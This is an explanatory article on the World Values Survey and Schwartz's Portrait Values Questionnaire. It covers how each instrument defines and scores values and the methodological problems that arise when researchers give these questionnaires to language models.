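# The World Values Survey and Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire as measures of values in language models

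## Two instruments made for people and now given to language models

Social scientists wrote the World Values Survey (WVS) and the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to find out what people consider important. In recent years researchers have also given them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out what values the models' answers express. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing on such models, lists the theory behind the PVQ as the most widely used account of values in this work and the WVS as a tool for comparing models with whole societies.

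One WVS question is "How important is God in your life?" The interviewer shows a card numbered from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important) and records the number the respondent picks. Answers differ widely between countries. In the United States in 2017, 39.3% of 2,596 respondents chose 10 and 15.7% chose 1, according to IHSN's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2024), a page in a public catalogue of survey data. On IHSN's page for Czechia (2023), 6.2% chose 10 and 30% chose 1, and on its page for Egypt (2023), 96.8% chose 10. These figures are not weighted to make each sample match its country's population, but no plausible weighting would close gaps this large.

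A PVQ respondent reads a short description, or portrait, of another person, such as someone who finds it important to look after those close to them. The respondent then rates their similarity to that person on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". This example comes from the 57-item PVQ-RR, the version that Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave to six language models in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024).

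Respondents who pick 10 on the World Values Survey's God question are stating a view about God directly. On the PVQ, respondents rate how much they resemble the person in each portrait, and researchers infer their values from the ratings. A single PVQ rating means little by itself, because someone who answers "very much like me" to every portrait has expressed no priorities. Researchers therefore score each value against the respondent's average over all the items. Answers to the God question are informative without this correction, and researchers combine them with nine other indicators to place whole societies on a map.

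### Who made them, and what for

The WVS grew out of the European Values Study. According to that study's *History*, an informal group of academics came together in the late 1970s, as the first elections to the European Parliament approached. They wanted to know whether Europeans shared common values, and whether Christian values still permeated European life or another system of meaning was replacing them. Interviews followed in ten European countries in 1981. Affiliated groups on other continents used the same questionnaire, and the pooled data covered 26 nations.

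Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, took a leading part in extending the surveys to the rest of the world. He says in *Modernisation, Cultural Change and the Persistence of Traditional Values* that their great merit was finally letting researchers trace how values change. The surveys suit this purpose because they give a standard questionnaire to a representative sample of each society, with a new wave every few years. The World Values Survey reports that it has covered almost 120 societies since 1981. Its seventh wave reached 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

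Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied the motives of individuals. His theory, published in 1992, starts from needs that people everywhere have to meet: bodily needs, coordination with others, and the survival of the group. It defines values as the goals in which people represent those needs to themselves. Respondents to his first questionnaire rated abstract terms such as "social justice" as guiding principles in their lives, which people with little schooling found difficult. The PVQ, which dates from 2001, replaced the abstract terms with portraits. Schwartz simplified the wording until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

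In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) spells out the assumption behind the portraits, which is that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them when they compare themselves with someone else. This assumption is about human self-knowledge, so applying it to a language model requires a separate argument.

### Value, attitude, construct, reliability, validity

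Schwartz defines a *value* as a desirable goal that applies across situations and guides a person's choices, and people rank some of these goals above others. Honesty is an example, since it applies to work, sport, politics and friendship. An *attitude* is a judgement about a particular thing. WVS respondents report attitudes when they rate their confidence in the police or say whether divorce can be justified.

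The distinction matters because several values can lie behind one attitude. Schwartz raised this problem with survey research in general, and Inglehart's work in particular, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written to propose questions for the European Social Survey. In one of Inglehart's lists, which the WVS still uses, respondents choose the most important of four aims: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Schwartz pointed out that an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control could choose free speech, even though that choice presumably suggests tolerance and open-mindedness. The God question has features of both concepts, since respondents rate importance in their own lives, as they should in a question about values, but the rating concerns one object, as an attitude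 does.

A *construct* is what an instrument's makers want it to measure, such as devotion to the people one is close to. It is distinct from the answers the instrument collects, such as a tick in the box "like me".

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Students in Israel filled in the PVQ twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two scores was 0.84 for power and 0.66 for self-direction. A correlation of 1 would mean that the students had kept the same positions relative to one another. In Germany, with six weeks between the sittings, the correlations for the ten values ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

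*Validity* is the degree to which an instrument measures the construct it is meant to measure, and one way to check it is to predict something outside the questionnaire. Schwartz expected students of economics and business to care more about power and achievement than humanities students, and less about universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). In Israel, 47 economics students averaged 3.54 on power and 4.17 on achievement, compared with 2.66 and 3.76 for 36 humanities students. The economics students also scored lower on universalism, as predicted, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are decent support for the questionnaire's validity, though both groups were small.

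A language model can be perfectly reliable simply because the researcher has set the software to always choose the most probable answer. The model will then normally fill in the same form the same way every time, but this consistency is not evidence of validity.

### How a model takes a questionnaire

A language model receives a text, the *prompt*, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To administer a questionnaire, the researcher writes a prompt that contains the items, the scale and an instruction on the answer format. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of the goals that developers set for large models, describes the usual way to convert each self-report question into a scoring or multiple-choice task.

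Rozen and colleagues stayed close to the human version of the PVQ. They put all 57 portraits into one prompt, kept the usual instructions, and added an instruction to answer without elaborating, so that the model would return only scores. The WVS needs more alteration, because an interviewer normally conducts it and many of its questions are about the respondent's own life. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer. He also changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" for the same reason, and ended up with 143 questions. This rewording changes the construct, because someone whose family matters little to him can still truthfully say that family is very important in human life.

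Prompts for language models can also impose a *forced answer format*. Libovický's shorter prompts end with an instruction to give a number "and nothing else". *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) has the model return a machine-readable list with a number from 1 to 6 for every portrait. World Values Survey interviewers are instructed to explain to human respondents that no answer is right or wrong. They do not read out "don't know" as an option, but they record it when a respondent volunteers it. Six of the 1,200 Czechs did so on the God question, and three more gave no answer. A model told to give only a number can do neither without disobeying the instruction. Some researchers loosen the format by having the model write out its reasons before it gives a number.

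Which number comes out depends partly on a setting called *temperature*. For every token *i* that could come next, the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. Suppose that at *T* = 1 a model gives the answer "5" a probability of 60%, "6" 30% and "4" 10%. Lowering *T* to 0.7, a common choice in these studies, changes these probabilities to about 69%, 26% and 5%. As *T* approaches zero, the model answers "5" every time. Programmers call this *greedy decoding*, and it hides the 30% probability that the model gave "6" at *T* = 1.

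At any temperature above zero, a single answer is one draw from a distribution, so researchers repeat the prompt many times. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which used the 40-item PVQ to simulate groups of people, repeated each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. Libovický found that he needed about 100 runs for a stable estimate of the average gap between a model and a population, and that most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

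These settings can determine the result. Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers. On this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When he sampled answers from a small model made by the French company Mistral, which reasoned before answering, its distance from the American public was 0.022. With greedy decoding, the same model and prompts gave a distance of 0.188, almost three times that between Germany and Iran.

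Libovický treats each run as comparable to one survey respondent, which is convenient but may mislead. Czechs disagree about God because they have led different lives, while the answers to one prompt vary across runs because the software samples repeatedly from one set of probabilities.

To get answers that vary more like people's, researchers use a *persona prompt*, which tells the model to answer as a described person. Rozen and colleagues had models answer as people of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, and in another condition only as "Mr.", "Ms." or "Mx." with a surname. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told five GPT models to answer ten survey questions as an average human being born and living in a named country, for each of 107 countries and territories. They repeated everything with ten variants of the prompt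 so that the results would depend less on its exact wording.

### Three questions that studies run together

A set of answers from a model can serve as evidence on three separate matters:

1. *Expression.* What values does the model express when it answers as itself?
2. *Imitation.* Can the model reproduce the answers that a given population would give?
3. *Obligation.* Should the model's answers match that population's?

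*Knowing But Not Doing* uses the PVQ to measure the values a model expresses. One of its prompts introduces the questionnaire as a way to understand the values that guide the model's responses and behaviour, but then has the model answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state, which is a small piece of role-play. The natural way to check expressed values is to see whether a model that rates caring highly also writes and chooses accordingly. Libovický notes that surveys of people assume some such link between answers and behaviour, but that nothing guarantees it in language models.

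A model's imitation of a population is judged against human data, and the model's own leanings, if it has any, don't matter. A good imitation is evidence of the model's knowledge of that population. It has to match the spread of people's answers as well as the mean. American answers to the God question average 6.7, so a model that replied "7" on every run would come very close to the mean, but only 5.9% of American respondents chose 7. The two largest groups chose the opposite ends of the scale, and a good imitation would have to reproduce that split.

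Whether a model ought to match survey respondents depends on what developers and users want from it, and survey data alone can't settle this. Papers tend to imply such an obligation through their vocabulary. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) treats the combined World and European Values Survey data as a "ground truth" for cultural values, a term machine-learning researchers use for the correct answers against which they mark a model. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* asks models the God question under demographic personas, compares their answers with those of WVS respondents, and then retrains the models on the personas where they did worst. This makes sense for improving a simulator of public opinion, but it would take a further argument to show that a model speaking for itself ought to find God as important as its users' compatriots do.

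The study by Tao and colleagues involves all three. Its default prompt asks the model to imitate "an average human being". The researchers then treat the resulting position on the cultural map as an expression of the model's own cultural values. They measure how far that position is from each country's and call the distance cultural bias, which most readers will take to mean that the model ought to have been closer.

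## How the World Values Survey defines and scores values

Inglehart and another political scientist, Christian Welzel, created the cultural map on which Tao and colleagues measured their distances. They explain its axes with a theory of how economic security changes what people want, which Inglehart began to publish in the 1970s. The World Values Survey has no formal definition of a value comparable to Schwartz's. The closest its questionnaire comes is the introduction, in which the interviewer tells respondents that their answers will help to show what people everywhere "believe and want out of life". Both this description and the survey's questions cover much more than values.

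### Scarcity, upbringing and postmaterialism

Inglehart started from two hypotheses. The *scarcity hypothesis* is that people care most about what they need and are short of. Someone who has gone hungry puts food and wages ahead of free speech or clean rivers, which get more attention from people who have never had to worry about food or wages. The *socialisation hypothesis* is that people's basic priorities form before adulthood and change little afterwards. A man who grew up in a bombed city may still worry about prices thirty years later, when he owns a house and a car.

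Scarcity alone would make priorities rise and fall with household income. Combined with socialisation, it predicts differences between generations. Inglehart expected western European publics to move slowly from *materialist* priorities, such as order and stable prices, to *postmaterialist* ones, such as free speech and a say in decisions, as people raised in post-war prosperity replaced those raised in depression and war. A burst of inflation should temporarily push every generation back towards materialism without closing the gaps between them.

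Inglehart used repeated surveys in western Europe from 1970 onwards to test whether the young were more postmaterialist simply because young people in every era are idealistic and grow out of it. The surveys let him follow cohorts, or groups of people born in the same years, over decades. If ageing were responsible, each cohort would have become more materialist as it got older. The cohorts moved towards materialism together when inflation was high and moved back afterwards, but they did not become steadily more materialist with age. This is good evidence of lasting differences between generations, but weaker evidence that childhood security caused them, since the younger cohorts also had more schooling.

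WVS interviewers still measure these priorities with the list of four national aims that Schwartz criticised. Keeping order and fighting rising prices count as materialist, while giving people more say and protecting free speech count as postmaterialist. The respondent names the most important aim and the next most important, and researchers classify the pair as materialist, postmaterialist or mixed. Two of the twelve possible ordered pairs are materialist, two are postmaterialist and eight are mixed, so a person choosing at random would be classified as mixed two times in three. Wave 7 interviewers also showed two other cards of four aims each, with items such as a stable economy, strong defence forces and a society in which ideas count for more than money. The format prevents respondents from rating every aim highly, a tendency that PVQ researchers have to correct for afterwards.

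By the late 1990s Inglehart had built postmaterialism into a broader account of modernisation, which he later developed with Welzel. In this account, industrialisation moves authority from religion and custom to science and the state, and people shift from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values. The later growth of a service economy brings more education and material security. People then shift from *survival* values, which put economic and physical safety first, to *self-expression* values, which include personal freedom, tolerance of people who live differently and a voice in politics.

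Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared countries in 2000 and found the pattern we would expect from this account. Secular-rational values correlated at 0.65 with the share of a country's economy in industry. Self-expression values correlated at 0.73 with the share in services and were unrelated to the share in industry. These figures compare different countries, so they are only indirect evidence of the order in which any one country changes. Religious history matters as well as wealth. The United States is rich and scores high on self-expression, yet its public is far more traditional than those of most other rich countries.

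### Who answers, and how

The World Values Survey has completed seven waves, in 1981–84, 1990–94, 1995–98, 1999–2004, 2005–09, 2010–14 and 2017–22. In Wave 7, national teams drew *probability samples*, in which every eligible person has a known chance of selection. Adults aged 18 or over were eligible if they had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language.

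The World Values Survey's description of the Wave 7 data sets targets for *effective* sample size: 1,200 in countries with more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller ones, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Effective size is usually smaller than the number of interviews. Teams save on travel by interviewing several people in one neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. With *m* interviews per neighbourhood and a correlation ρ between neighbours' answers, the effective size of a sample of *n* people is roughly

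*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ten interviews per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05 within neighbourhoods, the effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by 1.45, so a team would need 1,740 interviews to reach an effective 1,200. Only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less than the target, but the 1,200 interviews completed in Czechia would meet it only if clustering had not reduced precision at all.

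Earlier sampling rules were looser. According to IHSN, because full probability samples are expensive, the WVS let teams fill quotas (for example, a set number of women over 50) within small, randomly chosen clusters. Some apparent changes between waves may therefore reflect changes in sampling.

Most Wave 7 respondents answered an interviewer face to face. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page from GESIS, the German institute that archives the European data, lists the method for every country. Americans answered online or by telephone, Canadians online, and the Japanese by post. People may well rate God as more important to them when speaking to an interviewer than when filling in a web form, which complicates comparisons with the American figures. This can't explain the gap between Egypt and Czechia on the God question, because both countries used computer-assisted interviews in person.

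Teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. That rule leaves out many people in countries with dozens of languages. GESIS lists Hindi as the only language used for the survey in India, where more than half the population has a different mother tongue.

Published counts of the countries and territories in Wave 7 differ because the dataset grew. Version 5 covers 64, the number given in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. A final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The final dataset has 66 countries and territories and 97,220 respondents, according to GESIS. It includes Hong Kong, Macau, Puerto Rico and Northern Ireland as separate entries. The organisers had hoped to include 80 countries and territories, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey*.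 The wave is labelled "2017–2022", but the interviews in India took place in June and July 2023, more than six years after those in Bolivia.

The WVS also shares the work with the European Values Study, which has covered most European countries with its own questionnaire, including a core of questions common to both surveys. Their joint file for the period has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories, ten of which took part in both surveys. This division affects the choice of human data to compare with a model, because Wave 7 of the WVS alone has no respondents from France, Italy, Poland, Spain or Sweden. Those countries appear on the cultural map only when the two surveys are combined.

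Wave 7 remains the latest complete wave because Wave 8 is unfinished. Wave 8 began in January 2024 in Canada and Thailand. A year later, the World Values Survey (2025) listed 17 more places where interviews were under way or due to start soon, and said it was aiming for over 80 countries. National investigators raise the money for their own fieldwork, and teams in Germany, Mexico and elsewhere were still looking for funding, which helps explain the uneven coverage. The plan was to finish in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. The European partner, the European Values Study, started only in December 2025, with further countries following through 2026 (*Survey 2026*).

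Its questionnaire has 14 blocks:

- social values, attitudes and stereotypes
- happiness and well-being
- social capital, trust and membership of organisations
- economic values
- corruption
- migration
- security
- the postmaterialist index
- science and technology
- religious values
- ethical values and norms
- political interest and participation
- political culture and regimes
- demographics

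Many questions concern circumstances or knowledge. Respondents report whether their family has gone without enough food in the past year and how often people sell drugs in their streets. Three questions have right answers, including one on where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters.

### The ten indicators

Inglehart and Welzel use ten indicators for the map. The codes below come from the two surveys' combined data. The division between the axes follows *Inglehart's values*, a short list of the items and their wording. The last column is a rough classification of what respondents report.

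| Code | Indicator | Answers | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional to secular-rational** | | | |
| F063 | Importance of God in one's life | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | Priority |
| F120 | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Moral judgement |
| G006 | Pride in one's nationality | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud) | Feeling |
| E018 | Greater respect for authority in future | 1 (good), 2 (don't mind), 3 (bad) | Attitude |
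| Y003 | Autonomy index, from qualities that children should learn | Five points, −2 to 2 | Priority |
| **Survival to self-expression** | | | |
| A008 | Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) | State |
| E025 | Signing a petition | 1 (have done), 2 (might do), 3 (would never do) | Behaviour |
| F118 | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Moral judgement |
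| A165 | Trust in other people | 1 (most can be trusted), 2 (need to be very careful) | Belief |
| Y002 | Postmaterialist index, from four national aims | 1 (materialist), 2 (mixed), 3 (postmaterialist) | Priority |

For the autonomy index, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list of eleven. Researchers then count how many of the choices are obedience or religious faith and how many are independence or determination, and take the difference. A person who picks good manners, hard work, thrift, tolerance and imagination scores 0, as does someone who picks only obedience and independence from the four scored qualities.

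Researchers assign each of the ten items to an axis based on how its answers correlate with answers to the other nine, not its wording. Abortion and homosexuality therefore belong to different axes, even though respondents judge both on the same card with the same scale.

### From answers to coordinates

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* describes how to construct the map using the WVS Association's instructions. Tao and colleagues applied this method to 393,536 survey responses from 112 countries and territories, collected between 2005 and 2022.

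They first put the ten indicators on a common scale. For respondent *i* and indicator *k*, the standardised answer is

*z*ᵢₖ = (*x*ᵢₖ − mean of *x*ₖ) / (standard deviation of *x*ₖ)

If answers to the God question averaged 7 across all countries, with a standard deviation of 3, a respondent who chose 10 would get a *z* of 1, and one who chose 1 would get −2. Standardizing the answers this way gives the two-point trust question the same variance as the ten-point God question.

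The next step is *principal component analysis*, which replaces many correlated variables with a few weighted sums. The first component is the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that varies most between respondents when the overall size of the weights is fixed. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Tao and colleagues weighted respondents so that each sample matched its population, and calculated each correlation from everyone who answered both questions.

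The two components accounted for 39% of the variance in individuals' answers to the ten standardised indicators. If the indicators had been unrelated, any two components would have accounted for 20%. The axes therefore summarise a real pattern in those answers, but they don't capture the other 61% of the variation between people.

Tao and colleagues then used *varimax rotation*, which turns the two axes together, keeping them at right angles, so that as far as possible each indicator correlates strongly with one axis and weakly with the other. Rotation makes the axes easier to name without changing how much variance the pair explains, but it also means the data alone don't determine the names. Agner Fog, who compared many studies of cultural differences in 2020, found that before rotation the strongest dimension runs from the lower left of the map to the upper right, combining secular-rational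 with self-expression values. On that view, societies differ mainly along one dimension, which is roughly their level of development.

Finally, the rotated scores go through a published rescaling:

*x* = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

Here *x* is the position from survival to self-expression values, and *y* is the position from traditional to secular-rational values. A respondent with average scores on both components (PC1 = PC2 = 0) lands at (0.38, −0.01). The centre of the map, (0, 0), corresponds to PC1 = −0.38 / 1.81 ≈ −0.21 and PC2 = 0.01 / 1.61 ≈ 0.01, so it is slightly closer to the survival end than the average respondent is.

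The same inversion shows how large the distances on the map are. Take a society plotted at (2, 1), in the upper right, where the countries of Protestant Europe cluster:

PC1 = (2 − 0.38) / 1.81 ≈ 0.90

PC2 = (1 + 0.01) / 1.61 ≈ 0.63

Component scores normally have a standard deviation of 1 across the pooled respondents, so the average member of this society is 0.90 standard deviations above the pooled average on self-expression. That is a large difference between groups, but there is still plenty of overlap. If scores within the society followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, about 13% of its people would be closer to survival values than the pooled average.

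Tao and colleagues placed each country by averaging its respondents' rescaled scores within each survey year and then averaging the years. A country that took part in 2006 and 2018 therefore appears midway between its positions for those years, even if its public changed a lot between them. They dropped Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions, which left 107 countries and territories.

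The two multipliers also affect distances on the map. Two societies that differ by one standard deviation are 1.81 apart if the difference is in self-expression values and 1.61 apart if it is in secular-rational values, so a straight-line distance gives about 12% more weight to self-expression.

### Why happiness and petitions are on a map of values

Several of the ten indicators are not values in Schwartz's sense. Happiness is a state, and people can be unhappy because they are ill. Signing a petition is an act that depends on opportunity as well as conviction, since a willing person may live where nobody circulates petitions or where signing one is dangerous. Trust is partly a judgement about one's neighbours, and people who live where theft is common have good reason to be careful.

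Inglehart and Welzel accept this mixture because they intend the axes to describe societies. They argue that where most people are secure, the public tends to be happier, more trusting, more tolerant and more active in politics. They use happiness and petition signing as signs of that general condition. It doesn't matter if some happy people are intolerant, as long as societies with more happy people are usually more tolerant.

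The statistics fit this defence. In Inglehart and Welzel's factor analysis of national differences, the two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variance, compared with the 39% that Tao and colleagues found among individuals. Averaging accounts for much of the difference. Suppose that 15% of the variance in each of two indicators is between countries and the rest is within them, that the true country averages are perfectly correlated, and that the two answers are uncorrelated within each country. The correlation between the indicators is then only 0.15 across individuals, but above 0.99 across countries with 1,200 respondents each, because individual differences cancel out in the averages.

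Two questions can therefore define an axis for nations even when a person's answer to one barely predicts their answer to the other. Defining axes this way is reasonable for mapping societies, but it gives little support for treating a person's position on the map as a measure of that person's values. The same doubt applies when researchers plot a single language model among the nations.

### Welzel's index of emancipative values

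Welzel later built a measure with a more definite meaning. *Emancipative values*, as Welzel explains in *Online Appendix ⦁ Freedom Rising* (2013), favour a life free from external domination and combine an emphasis on freedom of choice with one on equality of opportunity. He looked through the surveys for repeated questions that fitted this description and settled on twelve. For the map, correlations determine how much each answer counts. Welzel instead gave his four groups of three items equal weight. All four run from 0 to 1:

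- **Autonomy.** Respondents choose the qualities that children should learn at home. They get a point each for naming independence, for naming imagination and for leaving out obedience, and the score is the average.
- **Equality.** Respondents react to three statements: that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, that university matters more for a boy, and that men make better political leaders. Stronger disagreement gives a higher score.
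- **Choice.** Respondents say how far homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable, from 1 to 10. Welzel subtracts 1 from each answer, divides by 9 and averages the three results.
- **Voice.** Respondents score for giving priority to free speech, to more say in government and to more say in jobs and communities, with more credit for a first choice than for a second.

The overall index is the average of the four:

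emancipative values = (autonomy + equality + choice + voice) / 4

Unlike the cultural map's autonomy index, autonomy here includes imagination and excludes religious faith and determination.

Welzel's written description and the program code he published with it differ in small ways. In the description, "agree" and "disagree" on the statements about university and political leaders count as 0.25 and 0.75, but in the code they count as 0.33 and 0.66. They also score voice differently. In the description, each aim scores 1 as a first choice and 0.5 as a second, and the voice score is the average of the three aims. Free speech and more say in government are on the same card, so they can't both be first choices, and the highest possible average is (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83. The code avoids this limit by giving the full point to anyone who picks both, in either order.

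A respondent who names independence and obedience but not imagination gets an autonomy score of 0.33. She disagrees that men have more right to a job, disagrees that university matters more for boys, and agrees that men make better political leaders, so her equality score is 0.66 with the code. She rates homosexuality 5, abortion 4 and divorce 8, for a choice score of 0.52. On one card she ranks free speech first and fighting rising prices second, and on the other she ranks economic growth first and more say at work second, for a voice score of 0.58. Her overall index is 0.52 with the code, or 0.50 if the researcher follows the written description. The difference is small, but anyone comparing scores from two studies should check that both used the same version.

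Scoring a respondent with complete answers on Welzel's index requires no data about anyone else. But the cultural map needs means, standard deviations and component weights from the pooled surveys, and these change when researchers add countries or waves. The index also handles missing answers better. If one of its four parts is missing, Welzel's code estimates the total from the other three, using weights he obtained from respondents with complete answers.

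The twelve items still mix several things. Those on national aims and children's qualities measure priorities, those on abortion and divorce measure moral judgements, and "men make better political leaders" is a claim about the world. Welzel did leave out happiness, trust and petitions. His evidence against happiness and trust came from 327,829 respondents, whom he divided into ten culture zones, analysing each zone separately. He calculated each item's *loading*, its correlation with the factor it is supposed to share with the other items. Trust had a loading of 0.53 on self-expression values in a zone made up mainly of Protestant northern Europe, but −0.26 in a group of largely Muslim countries from Morocco to Iran, where more trusting people tended to have slightly lower self-expression scores. Loadings for happiness ranged from −0.19 to 0.39.

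The four parts of emancipative values had positive loadings in every zone, with averages between 0.55 and 0.67. The weakest loading was 0.27, for equality in a zone that runs from Pakistan to the Philippines. The index is more coherent than the one it replaced, though tests of measurement invariance require more than consistent loadings.

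## How the Portrait Values Questionnaire defines and scores values

Welzel built his index from questions already in the surveys, whereas Schwartz first defined what a value is, derived a list of values from a theory of human needs, and then wrote questions to measure them. His definition, repeated in Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), is that values are "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group.

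Because these goals apply across situations, the portraits in the PVQ do not specify a setting. Schwartz accepts that priorities shift somewhat with circumstances, and researchers who want to know what people value at work can adapt the instructions. *Varying in importance* means that people differ mainly in how they rank the values, since most hold nearly all of them to some degree. The ranking matters because most decisions involve a trade-off. A woman who takes a well-paid job far from her elderly parents may care a great deal about them but more about something else.

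### Ten values in four groups

The 1992 theory has ten values, each of which serves one or more of the three universal needs. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives conformity from the needs of groups, which can't last unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt other members. Self-direction comes partly from the individual's need for mastery. The table lists the ten values and the narrower ones into which Schwartz and his colleagues divided them in 2012.

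| Group | Value (1992) | Goal | Narrower values (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-transcendence** | Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |
| | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| **Conservation** | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Rules, interpersonal |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition, humility |
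| | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal, societal |
| **Self-enhancement** | Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Dominance, resources, face |
| | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Unchanged |
| **Openness to change** | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged |
| | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |
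| **Between openness and self-enhancement** | Hedonism | Pleasure | Unchanged |

Schwartz meant the list to cover every basic value people recognise anywhere, though he concedes that nobody can prove a list complete. To look for gaps, researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were important in their culture and missing from the questionnaire. Schwartz assigned each new item to one of the ten values in advance. The new items correlated with the others as he expected, and no eleventh value emerged.

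Health fits less well. In 45% of 255 samples, answers about being healthy were not close to answers about security, the value Schwartz had assigned them to. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues concluded that health is probably a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures, but they did not add it to the theory.

### Why the values should form a circle

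Schwartz's main claim is that acting on one value makes others easier or harder to realise. Pursuing one's own success often takes time away from helping people who need it, so achievement tends to conflict with benevolence. Success also brings status, so achievement is compatible with power. Someone who is always looking for novelty will find it hard to keep up old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition.

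Schwartz worked through all the pairs this way and arrived at a circle. The 1992 order is universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which sits next to universalism. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides conflict. Two axes summarise the circle, one opposing openness to change and conservation, the other opposing self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

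Schwartz compares the value circle to the colour circle, in which red shades into orange without a boundary. Researchers choose where to divide the circle, so four, ten or nineteen values can all describe it. The theory specifies only the order of the values, not the distances between them.

This is a riskier claim than a list of values would be, because data could contradict it in several ways:

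- People who rate power highly could also tend to rate universalism highly, more than they do achievement, which would put two supposed opposites side by side.
- Portraits written for one value could correlate better with portraits for a distant value than with each other.
- The order could differ from country to country.
- An outside variable, such as voting, could have correlations with the values that jump up and down around the circle. If the theory is right, they should fall steadily in both directions from the value with the highest correlation to the one with the lowest.

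### From ten values to nineteen

The ten values were awkward to measure because several of them are broad. Schwartz had chosen varied items to cover each one, so items for the same value often correlated weakly with one another, and items near a boundary also partly measured the neighbouring value. In 2012 he and his colleagues looked for better ways to divide the values. They checked each definition for separable parts, and then checked whether those parts had separated in existing data from 344 samples in 83 countries.

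The original security value combined personal safety with order in society, so a single score could not show which of the two predicted a given attitude. When researchers in Italy, Spain and Germany scored them separately, concern for order in society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for personal safety did not.

Three of the nineteen values are on borders between groups. Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement, as it did in 1992. *Face*, which means protecting one's public image, lies between self-enhancement and conservation. *Humility*, which means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, lies between conservation and self-transcendence. Researchers can combine the narrower values to recover the original ten. *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) reports that several of the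 narrower values could also be distinguished in older PVQ-40 answers from 7,352 people in 13 countries.

### Portraits in place of abstract words

The Schwartz Value Survey, the PVQ's predecessor, lists 57 abstract terms, each with a short gloss, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents pick their most and least important values, then rate every term from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This takes most people 10 to 20 minutes. Schwartz recommends the survey only for people aged 16 or over and considers it unsuitable for online use because respondents must read through the lists before rating anything.

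Schwartz wanted a new format for scientific as well as practical reasons. All the evidence for the circle of values had come from one questionnaire, so the circle might have been a product of that questionnaire. The PVQ let him test the same theory with a different task.

PVQ respondents read descriptions of a person that don't use the word "value", such as "It is important to her to have a good time" (hedonism) or "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" (conformity), and say how much this person is like them. Schwartz and Cieciuch prefer this to asking how much the respondent is like the person. Respondents know only what the person wants, so they should compare themselves with her on that alone. If they started by thinking about themselves, they might focus on their age or temperament instead.

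The portraits also describe goals rather than traits, because someone can value creativity without being creative. Each respondent receives a version that matches their gender, so researchers who give the questionnaire to a language model have to pick a version or rewrite the pronouns.

Respondents choose one of six answers, scored from 1 to 6: "not like me at all", "not like me", "a little like me", "moderately like me" ("somewhat like me" in earlier versions), "like me" and "very much like me". The first two deny any similarity, and the other four express increasing degrees of it. Schwartz included more answers for similarity because people tend to regard values as good and seldom reject them, so finer distinctions are more useful at that end of the scale. Data files from the European Social Survey (ESS), a survey of national populations that uses the PVQ-21, number the answers in the opposite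 direction, with 1 for "very much like me", so anyone comparing them with a model's answers on the usual scale has to reverse them first.

The three main versions differ as follows:

| | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 40 | 21 | 57 |
| Sentences per portrait | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Values | 10 | 10 | 19, which combine into 10 |
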